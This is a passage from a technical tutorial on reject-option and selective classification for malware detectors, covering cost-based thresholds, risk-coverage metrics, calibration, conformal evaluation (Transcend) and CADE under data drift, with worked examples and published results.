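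Rejection also discards correct answers. At a threshold of 0.9, predictions just below the threshold are right nine times out of ten, so rejecting ten of them prevents one error and sends nine correct verdicts to an analyst. Rejecting the least confident predictions is most efficient because they are little better than guesses. As the threshold rises, preventing each further error takes more rejections.

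If the probabilities are exact, developers can estimate the error rate without labels. Every accepted input adds $1-p_{\max}$ to the expected number of errors, so 1,000 accepted apps with an average $p_{\max}$ of 0.97 should contain about 30 errors. Chow recommended this kind of calculation because finding errors by hand was slow and expensive. But Fukunaga and Kessell, in a 1972 paper in the same collection, found that such estimates are too low when the probabilities come from a model fitted to limited data, as they nearly always do.

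### When some errors cost more than others

Missing malware is usually worse than a false alarm. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the general form of the rule, in which the classifier calculates the expected loss for each possible verdict and rejects if even the lowest is greater than the loss for rejecting.

Suppose the loss is 10 for a missed malicious app, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a rejection, and let $p$ be the probability that an app is malware. Calling the app harmless has an expected loss of $10p$, which is lower than the 0.5 for rejection only if $p<0.05$. Calling it malware has an expected loss of $1-p$, which is lower than 0.5 only if $p>0.5$. The classifier should therefore reject when $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.5.

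| Probability of malware | Cost of "harmless" | Cost of "malware" | Cost of rejecting | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.50 | harmless |
| 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.50 | reject |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | reject |
| 0.45 | 4.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | reject |
| 0.60 | 6.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | malware |

Every app in the rejection band is more likely to be harmless than malware. An app with a 6% chance of being malware goes to an analyst, while one with a 55% chance is classified as malware without review. Uncertainty sampling would pick the second app before the first, because it selects apps whose chance of being malware is closest to 50%.

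Without a reject option, the detector would switch verdicts at $p=1/11$, or about 0.09, where both verdicts have an expected cost of 0.91. If a rejection cost more than that, it would never be worthwhile. At a rejection cost of 0.8, the rejection band shrinks to values of $p$ between 0.08 and 0.20.

Few companies know these costs precisely. Franc and colleagues point out that errors and rejections may be measured in different units, such as infected phones and hours of work. The cost of a rejection also varies, since one more app in quarantine matters little on a quiet day but a lot when the analysts are already behind.

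### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

Even without fixing any costs, developers can measure how the error rate changes as the classifier rejects more. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the classifier accepts input $i$ and 0 if it rejects it, and let $e_i$ be 1 if its prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. For $N$ inputs,

$$\text{coverage}=\frac1N\sum_i a_i,\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\sum_i a_i e_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

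Here are ten invented predictions, ordered from most to least confident, three of them wrong. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the classifier accepts that prediction and all those above it.

| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.97 | right | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | right | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.92 | right | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
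| 0.90 | wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.84 | right | 0.6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.78 | right | 0.7 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.70 | wrong | 0.8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.62 | right | 0.9 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 0.55 | wrong | 1.0 | 3 | 0.30 |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, which can fall as coverage increases. Here, accepting seven predictions instead of five lowers the selective risk from 0.20 to 0.14, because the two extra predictions are correct.

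The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the average of the selective risks in the table, which is 0.128. Lower is better. A perfect ranking would put the same three errors last and have an AURC of 0.065, while a random ranking would average 0.30. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because at full coverage the classifier must accept its errors too. AURC therefore depends on both how often the classifier is wrong and how well its confidence distinguishes errors from correct predictions. To separate the two, some researchers subtract the AURC of a perfect ranking, which leaves about 0.06 here.

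AURC also weights errors at the top of the ranking very heavily. In a list of ten, an error in first place adds 0.293 to the area and one in last place adds 0.01. Traub and colleagues conclude in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) that AURC does not meet basic requirements for comparing selective classifiers. They propose a variant, AUGRC, which multiplies each selective risk by its coverage before averaging. An error in first place then counts ten times as much as one in last place, compared with 29 times under AURC.

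The weighting can matter in practice. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to sort small photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and compared several confidence scores on 10,000 test images. The entropy of the network's probabilities had an AURC of 0.0086. A score that combined entropy, the highest probability and a distance measure had an AURC of 0.0136, which is 58% worse. Among the 5,000 images each score ranked as most trusted, the network misclassified 8 when ranked by entropy and 34 when ranked by the combined score. At 90% coverage, the difference was much smaller, with 281 errors for entropy and 286 for the combined score. A company that can review one input in ten would see almost no difference between the two, so it should compare scores at the coverage it will use.

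For malware, plain selective risk has the same weakness as accuracy. Suppose a detector receives 900 harmless and 100 malicious apps, rejects 50 of the malicious ones and labels all the other apps harmless. Its selective risk is only about 0.05, although it has let half of the malware through. The definition that Franc and colleagues use allows different weights for different errors, and counting each missed malicious app as 10 errors raises the risk to 0.53.

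### Ranking well and being calibrated

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that 80% of predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right. It ranks well if right predictions get higher scores than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other.

Suppose classifiers A and B make the same ten predictions, seven right and three wrong. A has a confidence of 0.70 in every prediction, so its confidences are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which predictions to reject. B has a confidence of 0.99 in the seven right predictions and 0.98 in the three wrong ones. B is badly overconfident, yet rejecting predictions with confidence below 0.985 would reject exactly the three errors.

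Chow's rule does poorly with both. If a rejection costs 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. A rejects all ten predictions, at a total cost of 1.0, and B accepts all ten, at a total cost of 3.0. A threshold of 0.985 would reduce B's total cost to 0.3. Developers who calculate a threshold from costs therefore need calibrated probabilities, while those who choose one by testing different values on labelled data need only a good ranking.

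Recalibration would fix B but not A. It usually rescales the scores with an increasing function, which could turn 0.99 into nearly 1 and 0.98 into nearly 0, but it leaves A's equal scores equal. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, split the gap between a classifier and perfect ranking into several parts, including unpredictable labels, a model that is too simple, and poor ranking. In their experiments, a common recalibration method for neural networks improved calibration but not ranking. Combining several models or using more of a network's internal features did more to close the gap.

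In Gogulapati's results, the combined score was slightly better calibrated as a probability of error than a version without the distance measure, but worse at ranking errors as more doubtful than correct predictions. The average gap between predicted and actual error rates was 0.019 for the combined score and 0.026 without the distance measure. The chance that a random error looked more doubtful than a random correct prediction was 0.88 for the combined score and 0.92 without the distance measure. These figures come from a single trained network. The calibration difference is small enough to be chance, but the ranking difference is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test images.

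Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, found a larger difference between scores on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared the network's highest class probability with the variation in its output when random parts of the network are switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% using the highest probability and more than 20% using the variation. The highest probability is often a poor estimate of the chance that a prediction is right, but here it ranked the predictions better than the variation did.

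### Setting the threshold

Developers can set a threshold from costs, a quota of rejections or a target error rate. Franc and colleagues proved that all three goals lead to the same kind of rule, differing only in the value used: accept an input if its expected loss is below that value, and reject it if the loss is above. In the table of ten predictions, a quota of three rejections, a target selective risk of at most 0.15 and a rejection cost of 0.4 all lead to accepting the top seven. With that rejection cost, seven acceptances give the lowest total cost, 2.2 (one error plus three rejections at 0.4 each).

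Chow's rule sets the reject threshold directly from the costs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that this rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each class can then do better. Separate thresholds suit malware detection, where a detector may be reliable when it raises an alarm but not when it calls an app harmless. However, each threshold needs enough labelled examples of its own. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) recommends choosing the threshold from error rates measured on labelled data instead of relying on the probabilities.

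A quota makes more sense when the limit is how many inputs people can handle. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies this case, in which rejected inputs take time to process but nobody can assign a numerical penalty to a rejection. If analysts can review 50 of the 5,000 apps that arrive each month, developers sort a recent month's apps by confidence and set the threshold so that the lowest 1% fall below it. This requires no labels, but it doesn't measure how many errors remain among the accepted apps.

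The third way is to demand an error rate. In the table, accepting seven predictions gives a measured selective risk of 0.14, but one error in seven is very little evidence. The true rate could be as high as 52% at the usual 95% confidence level. Geifman and El-Yaniv devised a method that allows for this uncertainty. It takes a trained classifier, $m$ labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, a target error rate $r^*$ and a small permitted probability of failure $\delta$:

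1. Sort the examples by confidence and set the threshold in the middle, so that the classifier accepts the upper half.
2. Count the accepted examples, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
3. Find the error rate $b$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would be very unlikely, by solving
$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom nj b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{\lceil\log_2 m\rceil}.$$
4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, lower the threshold to accept more examples. Otherwise raise it.
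5. Repeat from step 2, halving the range of possible thresholds each time, for $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ rounds in all.

The right-hand side divides $\delta$ by the number of rounds because each threshold tried is another chance for the error count to be low by luck. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true selective risk is no higher than the final $b$. If the confidence score ranks predictions badly, $b$ may stay above the target, and the method then reports that higher bound.

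Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\delta$ to 0.001 and tested the thresholds on separate images. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Images | Coverage, 2% target | Error, 2% target | Coverage, 5% target | Error, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 1.5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.3% | 1.9% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet | 25.9% | 1.6% | 48.8% | 4.7% |

Every error rate stayed below its target, but coverage varied widely. Without rejection, the network was right about 94% of the time on CIFAR-10, so it had to reject only 15% of images to meet the 2% target. On CIFAR-100 it had to reject almost 80%, which would leave people to classify most of the images.

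The guarantee also requires many labels. For a single threshold at 95% confidence, showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 accepted examples with no errors. In Gogulapati's experiment, which used a similar bound and a 5% target, coverage using entropy was 71% with 250 labelled images, 81% with 500 and 85% with 1,000. The combined score could not meet the target with 250. The actual error rate with 1,000 images was about 2%, well below the target, because the bound had to hold for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size at once.

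All three ways of setting a threshold assume that future inputs resemble the data used to set it. Under drift, probabilities stop matching success rates, the share of low-confidence inputs changes, and the statistical guarantee no longer applies, so a threshold that was set correctly can become unsuitable. Suppose the earlier spam filter, whose labels flipped for a tenth of all messages, rejects every message with a confidence below 0.70. It rejects 40% of the stream but accepts all the flipped messages. Its selective risk is 0.10/0.60, or 17%, which is higher than the 10% it would have without a reject option, because it would have classified all the rejected messages correctly.

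Drift also makes it hard to collect the labels needed for a guarantee. The labels must come from a random sample of current inputs, so those chosen by uncertainty sampling can't be used. At 50 random labels a month, collecting 299 takes six months, and by then the oldest may no longer represent current data.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

A classifier can reject an input for two reasons, which Hendrickx and colleagues call ambiguity and novelty. An ambiguous input lies where the known classes overlap, or where the model is too simple to separate them. A novel input is unlike anything in the training data.

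Low confidence mainly indicates ambiguity. Suppose a detector uses a single feature, with values from 0 to 4 in its harmless training apps and from 6 to 10 in its malicious ones. Its estimated probability of malware rises with the value and passes 0.5 at 5. An app at 5 is ambiguous, so Chow's rule rejects it. An app at 60 is far from every training example, but the detector gives it a probability close to 1, so the rule accepts the prediction. Drebin can make the opposite mistake because it has no learned weights for features that were absent from its training data. A new malware family that relies on new API calls may score as if it had hardly any suspicious features.

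To reject novel inputs, developers have to measure how far each input is from past data, whatever the classifier predicts. They can use the distance to the nearest training examples, a boundary drawn around all the training data, or an estimate of how common similar inputs were in the past. Conformal evaluation, which several malware researchers use, compares an input with earlier examples of its predicted class.

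Few models can detect both ambiguous inputs and inputs unlike the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that classifiers such as support vector machines learn the boundary between classes but not how the training data were distributed, whereas density models learn that distribution without distinguishing the classes. A joint model of inputs and labels could detect both kinds of input, but it is hard to fit when there are many features. A simpler solution is to run two rejectors and quarantine an input if either rejects it.

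The reason for a rejection affects how useful a label is. Labels for a novel malware family fill a gap in the training data. Labels for ambiguous apps may not help at all, because if malicious and harmless apps have the same recorded features, more examples won't separate them. The developers would need new features or, if the problem is that the model is too simple, a more flexible model.

Rejecting inputs for novelty can lower coverage when none of them are novel. Gogulapati's distance measure, the distance from an image to the centre of its predicted class, was much worse than entropy at finding errors among ordinary test images. With the 5% target and 1,000 calibration images, it gave 62% coverage, compared with 85% for entropy. The measure was crude, and all the images came from the same collection as the training data, so the result is weak evidence about drift. It suggests that a novelty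 check should supplement a confidence threshold rather than replace it.

### Adding a threshold or learning to reject

In all the examples so far, developers train a classifier first and add a threshold afterwards. This works with almost any classifier, including one already in use. Its weakness, according to Hendrickx and colleagues, is that the classifier trains without information about which inputs it will later reject. It may distort its decision boundary to fit a few very hard examples that it will reject anyway.

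The alternative is to train the classifier and the rejector together, with a loss that penalises errors and rejections. One version for support vector machines learns two parallel boundaries and rejects inputs that fall between them. For neural networks, Rabanser and Papernot list SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training, which change the network's design or its loss so that it learns to predict and reject at the same time. Joint training can produce a better classifier for the inputs it accepts, but it takes more computation, and each method works only for the kind of model it was designed for.

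Changing the rejection rate of a jointly trained system can also mean retraining all of it. An operator can change a separate threshold in seconds, for instance when more apps arrive than analysts can review. This is a strong practical reason to start with a separate threshold when data drift. Joint training does not remove the need for updates either, because the deployed classifier and rejector stay fixed until someone retrains them.

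## Rejecting inputs that look unlike past data

A threshold on the classifier's probability accepts any input far from the decision boundary, even one unlike anything in the training data. Two methods from malware research compare each new input with earlier examples instead. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) measures how well an input fits the class the classifier predicts for it. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) measures the input's distance from the centre of every known class. Both methods run alongside an existing classifier, which still makes the predictions.

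### From a nonconformity score to a rejection

Transcend uses conformal evaluation, which starts with a nonconformity score that is higher the less an input resembles earlier examples of a class. Developers can usually take the score from the classifier itself. For a random forest, it can be the share of trees that vote against the class, and for a classifier that picks the nearest class centre, it can be the distance to that centre. For a linear SVM like Drebin, Barbero and colleagues use the negative of the distance from the decision boundary, so apps close to the boundary get the highest scores.

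A raw score means little by itself, so the next step compares it with the scores of earlier examples of the predicted class. If $S$ is the collection of those scores and $\alpha^*$ is the score of the new input, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{\#\{\alpha\in S:\alpha\ge\alpha^*\}}{\#S},$$

the share of earlier examples that are at least as nonconforming as the new one.

Suppose Drebin classifies a new app as harmless, at a distance of 1.5 from the boundary. Seven earlier harmless apps are at distances of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 2.0 and 2.6. The first five are closer to the boundary than the new app, so their nonconformity scores are higher, and the p-value is 5/7, or 0.714. If the threshold for harmless predictions is 0.2, Transcend accepts the prediction. An app at a distance of 0.5 would have a p-value of 1/7, or 0.143, and Transcend would quarantine it. Transcend uses a separate threshold and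 set of earlier examples for malware predictions.

The choice of score determines which inputs are rejected. In the earlier one-feature example, the malicious training apps had values from 6 to 10 and a strange new app had a value of 60. With a score based on distance from the boundary, the new app is less nonconforming than every earlier malicious app, so its p-value is 1 and Transcend accepts it. Its p-value would be 0 if the score were distance from the centre of the malicious class. With the boundary score, conformal evaluation mostly rejects ambiguous inputs, although its purpose is to find unfamiliar ones. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) uses the uncertainty of an ensemble of neural networks as the score, because a single model may estimate its uncertainty poorly when malware keeps changing.

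### Credibility and confidence

In this framework, a prediction's credibility is the p-value for the predicted class. Its confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value among the other classes, which is a different quantity from the confidence scores in the previous section. If an app's p-values are 0.32 for the predicted class and 0.08 for the other, the prediction has a credibility of 0.32 and a confidence of 0.92.

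According to Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, high confidence with low credibility suggests that an input fits no known class, while high credibility with low confidence suggests that it fits more than one. When Jordaney tested Drebin on data without deliberate drift, average credibility was about 0.5 for correct predictions and below 0.2 for wrong ones. Average confidence was above 0.9 for both, so only credibility helped to identify the errors.

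P-values can also be low for every class at once, whereas a classifier's probabilities have to add up to 1. Jordaney trained a classifier on seven families of Windows malware and gave it samples from an eighth, Tracur. The classifier assigned most of them to one of the seven, Vundo, with some probabilities above 0.5, but the p-values were close to zero for all seven families.

Conformal prediction, the theory behind Transcend's p-values, gives the reason for treating low credibility as a sign of drift. A conformal predictor outputs a set of labels, which includes every class whose p-value is above a chosen level $\varepsilon$. For p-values of 0.32 and 0.08, the set contains both classes at $\varepsilon=0.05$, one class at 0.1 and none at 0.4. The theory guarantees that the set contains the correct label with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. An empty set never contains the correct label,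 so at $\varepsilon=0.02$ at most 2% of inputs should get one. If 20% of a month's apps have credibility of 0.02 or less, one of the theory's assumptions has almost certainly failed.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new examples is equally likely. Drift violates this assumption because the newest examples differ systematically from the older ones. The guarantee then fails, and a p-value of 0.3 does not determine the chance of an error. Transcend uses p-values only as a diagnostic and relies on labelled data to set the threshold below which it rejects an example.

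Barbero and colleagues go a little further and interpret low credibility as a high probability that the input has drifted, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from a single input. Even in a stable stream, about 10% of a class's ordinary members have a p-value of 0.1 or less, because of how the p-value is defined. A rise in the number of low p-values is much better evidence of drift.

*Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025) applies credibility outside malware, to models that analyse and optimise computer programs. The system flags an input as drifting only if both the input's credibility and a second score, based on how many labels seem plausible, are low.

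### Four ways to calibrate

The earlier examples can't simply be the classifier's training data with the scores it gives them. The classifier has already fitted those examples, so they would look more typical of their class than new inputs do. Each example needs a score from a classifier that did not train on it, and there are four ways to get one:

| Method | How it works | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
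| Leave-one-out | Retrain once for every training example, leaving that example out | 1.9 CPU years (estimate) |
| Batched | Split the data into ten parts and retrain ten times, leaving one part out each time | 46.1 CPU hours |
| Single split | Train on one part of the data and score only the rest | 11.5 CPU hours |
| Cross-fold | Train ten classifiers as in the batched method, but keep all ten and let them vote | About 36 CPU hours |

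The times are for Barbero and colleagues' Android data, on which one training run of Drebin took about ten minutes. The original Transcend used leave-one-out calibration. Barbero and colleagues added the other three calibration methods in Transcendent, a new version of the framework.

The batched method pools the scores from all ten rounds, then uses a final classifier trained on all the data to compare new apps with the pool. This assumes that leaving out a tenth of the data moves the decision boundary about as little as leaving out one example, which is more plausible for a linear SVM than for a less stable classifier. The single split avoids that assumption but uses only a small part of the data for calibration, so an unlucky split can make it unreliable.

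In the cross-fold method, each of the ten classifiers tests a new app against its own calibration data, and the app passes if more than half accept it. Operators can change the required number of votes after deployment, for example to send more doubtful apps to analysts. Requiring all ten to agree proved too strict on the Android data, where the system eventually rejected every app. If the ten classifiers train in parallel, the method takes no longer than a single split.

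The methods that need less computation seem to lose little performance. Barbero and colleagues ran all four methods on a tenth of the training data from a set of Windows programs, which made leave-one-out feasible. The AUT of F1 on accepted programs was 0.97 for leave-one-out and the batched method, 0.94 for the single split and 1.00 for cross-fold. The single split did well given that its classifier had less training data. Without rejection, that classifier reached only 0.45, compared with about 0.7 for the others.

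### Choosing thresholds under a cap on rejections

Transcendent needs one threshold per class. Barbero and colleagues choose the thresholds that maximise F1 on the accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration data. Without that limit, a system could reach a very high F1 by accepting only a few easy predictions. On their data, 15% is about 20 apps a day, well below the estimated 80 that an average company can label.

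The original Transcend tried every combination of thresholds on a grid. With 100 possible values per class, that means 10,000 combinations for two classes and $10^{16}$ for eight. Transcendent uses a random search:

1. Draw a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each class.
2. Apply the thresholds to the calibration data, and discard them if they break the cap.
3. Keep them if the F1 on accepted apps is the best so far.
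4. Repeat up to 100,000 times, stopping early after 3,000 draws in a row without an improvement.

Barbero and colleagues compared grid search and random search for rejection thresholds, using a classifier trained on one month of apps and tested on the next 59 months. The grid search tried 1,317,520 pairs of thresholds and the random search tried 10,000. The researchers found no significant difference, since F1 rounded to 0.99 for both. The grid search's thresholds were still somewhat better, leaving 2,187 errors among the accepted apps compared with 3,259 for the random search. Without rejection, there were 23,015 errors.

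### The first test and why it was too easy

Jordaney and colleagues first tested Transcend on drift they created by combining two datasets. They trained Drebin on its original dataset of apps from 2010 to 2012 and tested it on 9,000 apps from Marvin, a separate collection covering 2010 to 2014. Half of the test apps were malicious.

| | Malware caught | Malware missed | Harmless apps passed | False alarms |
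|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test apps | 1,610 | 2,890 | 4,498 | 2 |
| Accepted | 1,610 | 504 | 4,257 | 2 |
| Rejected | 0 | 2,386 | 241 | 0 |

Recall rose from 0.36 without rejection to 0.76 among the accepted apps. Drebin caught no more malware than before, but recall rose because 83% of the malware it had missed went to quarantine. The drawback was that the quarantine contained 29% of all the test apps. Drebin had misclassified over 90% of those, which is an excellent result for a rejector.

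This experiment probably overstates how well Transcend detects ordinary drift. The training and test apps came from separately assembled collections, which differ for reasons other than age, much as apps from different markets do. Barbero and colleagues measured the difference between training and test malware with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. It was 697 for the two combined datasets but averaged 190 for apps from a single archive that drifted naturally over several years. Errors were easier to find in this experiment because apps from a different collection stand out from the training data more than gradually changing ones do.

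### Five years of Android apps

The later experiment by Barbero and colleagues avoids this problem. They took 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious apps from AndroZoo, trained and calibrated Drebin on those from 2014, and tested it month by month from 2015 to the end of 2018 without updating it. The table gives the AUT of F1 over the 48 test months:

| | Batched | Single split | Cross-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
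| No rejection | 0.480 | 0.440 | 0.483 |
| Accepted apps, credibility | 0.829 | 0.762 | 0.950 |
| Accepted apps, credibility and confidence | 0.822 | 0.887 | 0.962 |
| Accepted apps, probability | 0.531 | 0.388 | 0.532 |
| Rejected apps, credibility | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

Monthly F1 on accepted apps stayed above 0.8 for two years with both the batched method and the single split. Adding a confidence threshold helped the single split a lot but hardly helped the other methods, perhaps because it makes up for the single split's small calibration set. Cross-fold had the highest F1, but a system can also raise F1 by rejecting more apps, so a higher F1 alone doesn't make it the best method.

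The F1 scores of zero in the last row mean that Drebin would have correctly flagged none of the rejected apps as malicious. They do not show that it would have misclassified every rejected app, as Barbero and colleagues conclude, because F1 does not count harmless apps that are classified correctly. The rejected apps in the first Transcend test also had an F1 of zero, although Drebin had correctly classified 241 of them as harmless.

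Judging by the number of rejections, Transcendent seems to have quarantined many correctly classified apps here too. It rejected an average of 26 apps a day, or about 38,600 over four years. The whole dataset has only 26,387 malicious apps, including those from the training year, so at least 12,000 of the rejected apps were harmless. Drebin had probably classified most of these harmless apps correctly, since it raised only 965 false alarms during two years in the comparable experiment described earlier. The zeros do show that Drebin would have missed all of the rejected malware, so rejecting it was still valuable.

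P-values also seem to have worked far better than Drebin's probabilities, and Barbero and colleagues say that this justifies the extra computation. But for a linear SVM with two classes, the two should work about equally well. Within each predicted class, credibility and the probability from Platt scaling both rise with distance from the boundary, so they rank the apps in the same order, apart from ties. Any threshold on one therefore has a close equivalent on the other.

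The gap must therefore come from something else, possibly the threshold search. P-values on calibration data are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, so random thresholds cover the whole range of apps. Probabilities often bunch near 1, where few random thresholds fall. The classifiers also differed slightly. Even without rejection, the AUT for the batched method was 0.456 with probabilities and 0.480 with the SVM's own boundary. Repeating the comparison with probability thresholds set at the same percentiles as the p-value thresholds would be worthwhile.

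### Rejection rates as a warning

The share of rejected apps started near the 15% cap and rose each year, because the cap applies only to the calibration data. Developers who can't review that many apps can instead choose the thresholds that reject the fewest calibration apps while keeping F1 at 0.8 or higher. With those thresholds, the single split rejected less than 10% of apps throughout, but F1 on the accepted apps fell as drift continued.

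Barbero and colleagues recommend treating a rising rejection rate as a warning that the classifier needs retraining. This warning would be useful because it requires no labels, but an outside test suggests it is unreliable. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) trained classifiers to tell pairs of malware families apart and checked whether Transcendent's rejection rate rose when accuracy fell. With a single split, the correlation averaged 0.23 across pairs but reached 0.85 for one pair. With the cross-fold method, the average was −0.08. Separating two families is a different task from detecting malware, so the warning may work better in Barbero and colleagues' setting.

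### Other methods and other kinds of file

Barbero and colleagues compared Transcendent with two other methods over the first two test years. CP-Reject, which follows conformal prediction more strictly, picks the class with the highest p-value and rejects the most doubtful predictions in each batch. They set it to reject 15% of apps. Its F1 was similar on accepted and rejected apps, so its rejections were hardly better than random. They attribute this to the violation of exchangeability, which is plausible, but CP-Reject also used a random forest and a different nonconformity score, so the test does not isolate the cause.

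The other method was DroidEvolver, the detector that trains on its own pseudo-labels. It checks for drift by comparing each app with a small, fixed-size store of earlier ones, using a score much like credibility. In every test period it rejected more correct predictions than it kept. Barbero and colleagues suspect the store was too small to represent the real range of apps.

A classifier made of decision trees was trained on Windows programs from the first five months of 2017 and tested on those from the other seven. Unfamiliar malware surged in the sixth month of testing. Transcendent rejected more programs that month and accepted no additional errors, while thresholds on probabilities let errors through. This result is stronger evidence for using p-values than the Android result, although 59% of the programs were malicious, far more than in most real streams.

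PDF files from five weeks of 2012 hardly drifted. Probability thresholds worked much better on them than on Android apps, and CP-Reject improved too, as expected if drift had caused its poor results on the apps. Transcendent still did best. Its F1 on accepted files reached 1.0, and the predictions it rejected were all wrong except for a few correct detections in two test periods. Transcendent can therefore find errors in stable data too, which makes sense because it mostly rejects inputs near the decision boundary.

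### CADE: distance from every known class

Transcend depends on a good nonconformity score, but simple distances work poorly when each app has thousands of features, most of them absent. CADE therefore learns its own distance measure. It trains an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each input $x$ into a short list of numbers and a decoder reconstructs the input, $\hat x$, from that list. The training loss adds a term for pairs of examples:

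$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\Bigl[(1-y_{ij})\,d_{ij}^2+y_{ij}\max(0,\,m-d_{ij})^2\Bigr].$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the compressed versions of examples $i$ and $j$, and $y_{ij}$ is 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. With $m=10$, two examples at a distance of 4 add 16 to the bracket if they share a class, and training pulls them together. If their classes differ, they add 36, and training pushes them apart until the distance reaches 10. Training therefore forms a compact cluster for each class, with space between clusters where unfamiliar inputs can fall.

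CADE then checks each new input in four steps:

1. Find the centre of each class and the distance of every training example from its own centre.
2. For each class, calculate the median distance $\tilde d$ and the median absolute deviation, $\text{MAD}=b\cdot\text{median}\,|d-\tilde d|$, where $b$ is a constant, usually 1.48.
3. Measure the new input's distance $d$ from each centre and calculate $|d-\tilde d|/\text{MAD}$ for each class.
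4. Flag the input as drifting if even the lowest of these values is above 3.5.

Suppose the training examples of one class are 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0 from its centre. The median distance is 1.3, and the deviations from it are 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.7. Their median is 0.2, which scales to a MAD of about 0.30. An input 2.2 from the centre scores 3.0 and counts as a member of the class. An input 3.0 from the centre scores 5.7, and CADE flags it unless it fits another class. A more scattered class would have a larger MAD, so CADE would accept inputs farther from its centre. Because the limit is based on medians, a few odd training examples have little effect on it.

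CADE would flag even an input exactly at the centre of this class as drifting, because the formula would give it a score of 4.4 for being much closer than usual. This may rarely happen in practice, but counting only distances above the median would avoid it.

Analysts receive flagged inputs in order of distance from the nearest centre, farthest first. CADE also tries to explain the distance by searching for a small set of features that bring the input close to the centre when replaced with those of a typical member of the nearest class. For one sample of the Android malware family FakeDoc, it selected 42 features out of more than 1,000. Many concerned reading and sending text messages, which matches published descriptions of how FakeDoc signs its victims up for paid services.

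### How well CADE found new families

In their main Android test, Yang and colleagues took eight malware families from the Drebin dataset, left each one out of the training data in turn, and checked whether CADE could find its members among newer samples of the other seven. They repeated the test on network traffic with ordinary connections and three kinds of attack. F1 here measures how well a method finds the new class, not how well it detects malware. Effort is the number of samples an analyst inspects for each sample of the new class.

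| Method | Android F1 | Android effort | Network F1 | Network effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder without the pair term | 0.72 | 1.48 | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| Transcend | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| CADE | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The autoencoder without the pair term used the same distance check as CADE, so the pair term accounts for the difference in their results. Transcend's average recall on network traffic was 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.47. The average is misleading because these figures are consistent with finding essentially all of two attacks and none of the third.

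The comparison with Transcend is also somewhat unfair. Yang and colleagues used a neural network's probability as the nonconformity score. Barbero and colleagues object that this choice was arbitrary and that the test left out Transcend's thresholds. They suggest combining the two methods by using CADE's learned distance as the nonconformity score.

CADE did worst when the missing family was FakeInstaller. It could find all of that family's samples only at a precision of 82%, because it also flagged many samples from two known families. Those families had few training examples, and their newer variants looked quite different. Yang and colleagues count these as false alarms, but an analyst might well want to see them.

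CADE was also tested on 20,613 Windows malware samples from the security company Blue Hexagon. It was trained on the largest families and tested on samples from the following month, which included at least 155 new families. Its F1 was 0.97 with five known families, 0.95 with ten and 0.87 with fifteen, compared with 0.76 for Transcend with fifteen. CADE's F1 fell mainly because some new variants of known families lay farther from the centres of those families than samples from new families did. A real detector must handle hundreds of families, so its F1 could be much lower.

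These tests mostly concern new classes, whereas a malware detector has only two classes, and both change. Yang and colleagues briefly tried that case by training a detector on Drebin's data and testing it on Marvin's. Retraining with labels for 150 apps selected by CADE raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.92, while 150 apps selected by Transcend raised it only to 0.74. But drift between these two datasets was too easy to detect in the first Transcend test, and CADE did less well on the twelve years of gradual change in *LAMDA*.

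## Whether rejection still works as drift continues

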